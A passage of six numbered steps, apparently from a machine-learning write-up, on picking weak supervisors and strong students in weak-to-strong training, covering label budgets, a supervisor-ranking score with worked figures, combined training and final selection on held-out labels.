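
1. Collect about 1,000 true labels for comparing supervisors and another 500 or so for comparing students. Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled data can't always settle the choice supports this step. The 1,000 follows Klein and colleagues' advice on measuring error consistency. Include rare but important kinds of question on purpose.

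2. Drop any supervisor that is less accurate than the initial student, since Goel and colleagues found that such supervisors could make students worse. Avoid fine-tuned copies of the student's own base model too, because they can pass on hidden traits.

3. Rank the remaining supervisors by twice their error rate plus their error overlap with the student, with the lowest score best. A scores 2 × 15 + 12 = 42 and B scores 2 × 20 + 5 = 45. A difference of 7 is worth about 1 point of student accuracy. This step has the weakest support, because the factor of two comes from the borrowed rates of 42% and 28%. With rates from a trial run, use m × error rate + (c − m) × error overlap instead.

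4. Train students on the best two or three supervisors separately and on a combination of them. Begin the combined training with questions on which the supervisors agree, then add the rest and let the weights change. The results of Jeon and colleagues support this for images and, less strongly, for text. Without enough true labels to check the weights, equal weights limit the damage from a wrong guess, although they didn't help in the text-classification tests.

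5. Train one more copy of the strong model on the 1,000 true labels alone. If it beats every other student, the weak supervisors aren't adding anything useful. *Discrepancies are Virtue* uses the same comparison in its outperforming ratio.

6. Keep the student that is most accurate on the 500 labels held back in the first step. Ignore its gain over its supervisor and its PGR, which can favour a worse student. If the model will face other kinds of data, include some of those questions in the test, because Le and colleagues found that gains on one dataset often failed to carry over to others. This is the best-supported step, since it measures the result that the developer wants. If several students are close, the winner's score will tend to be slightly too high, and a fresh set of labels would give a fairer estimate.
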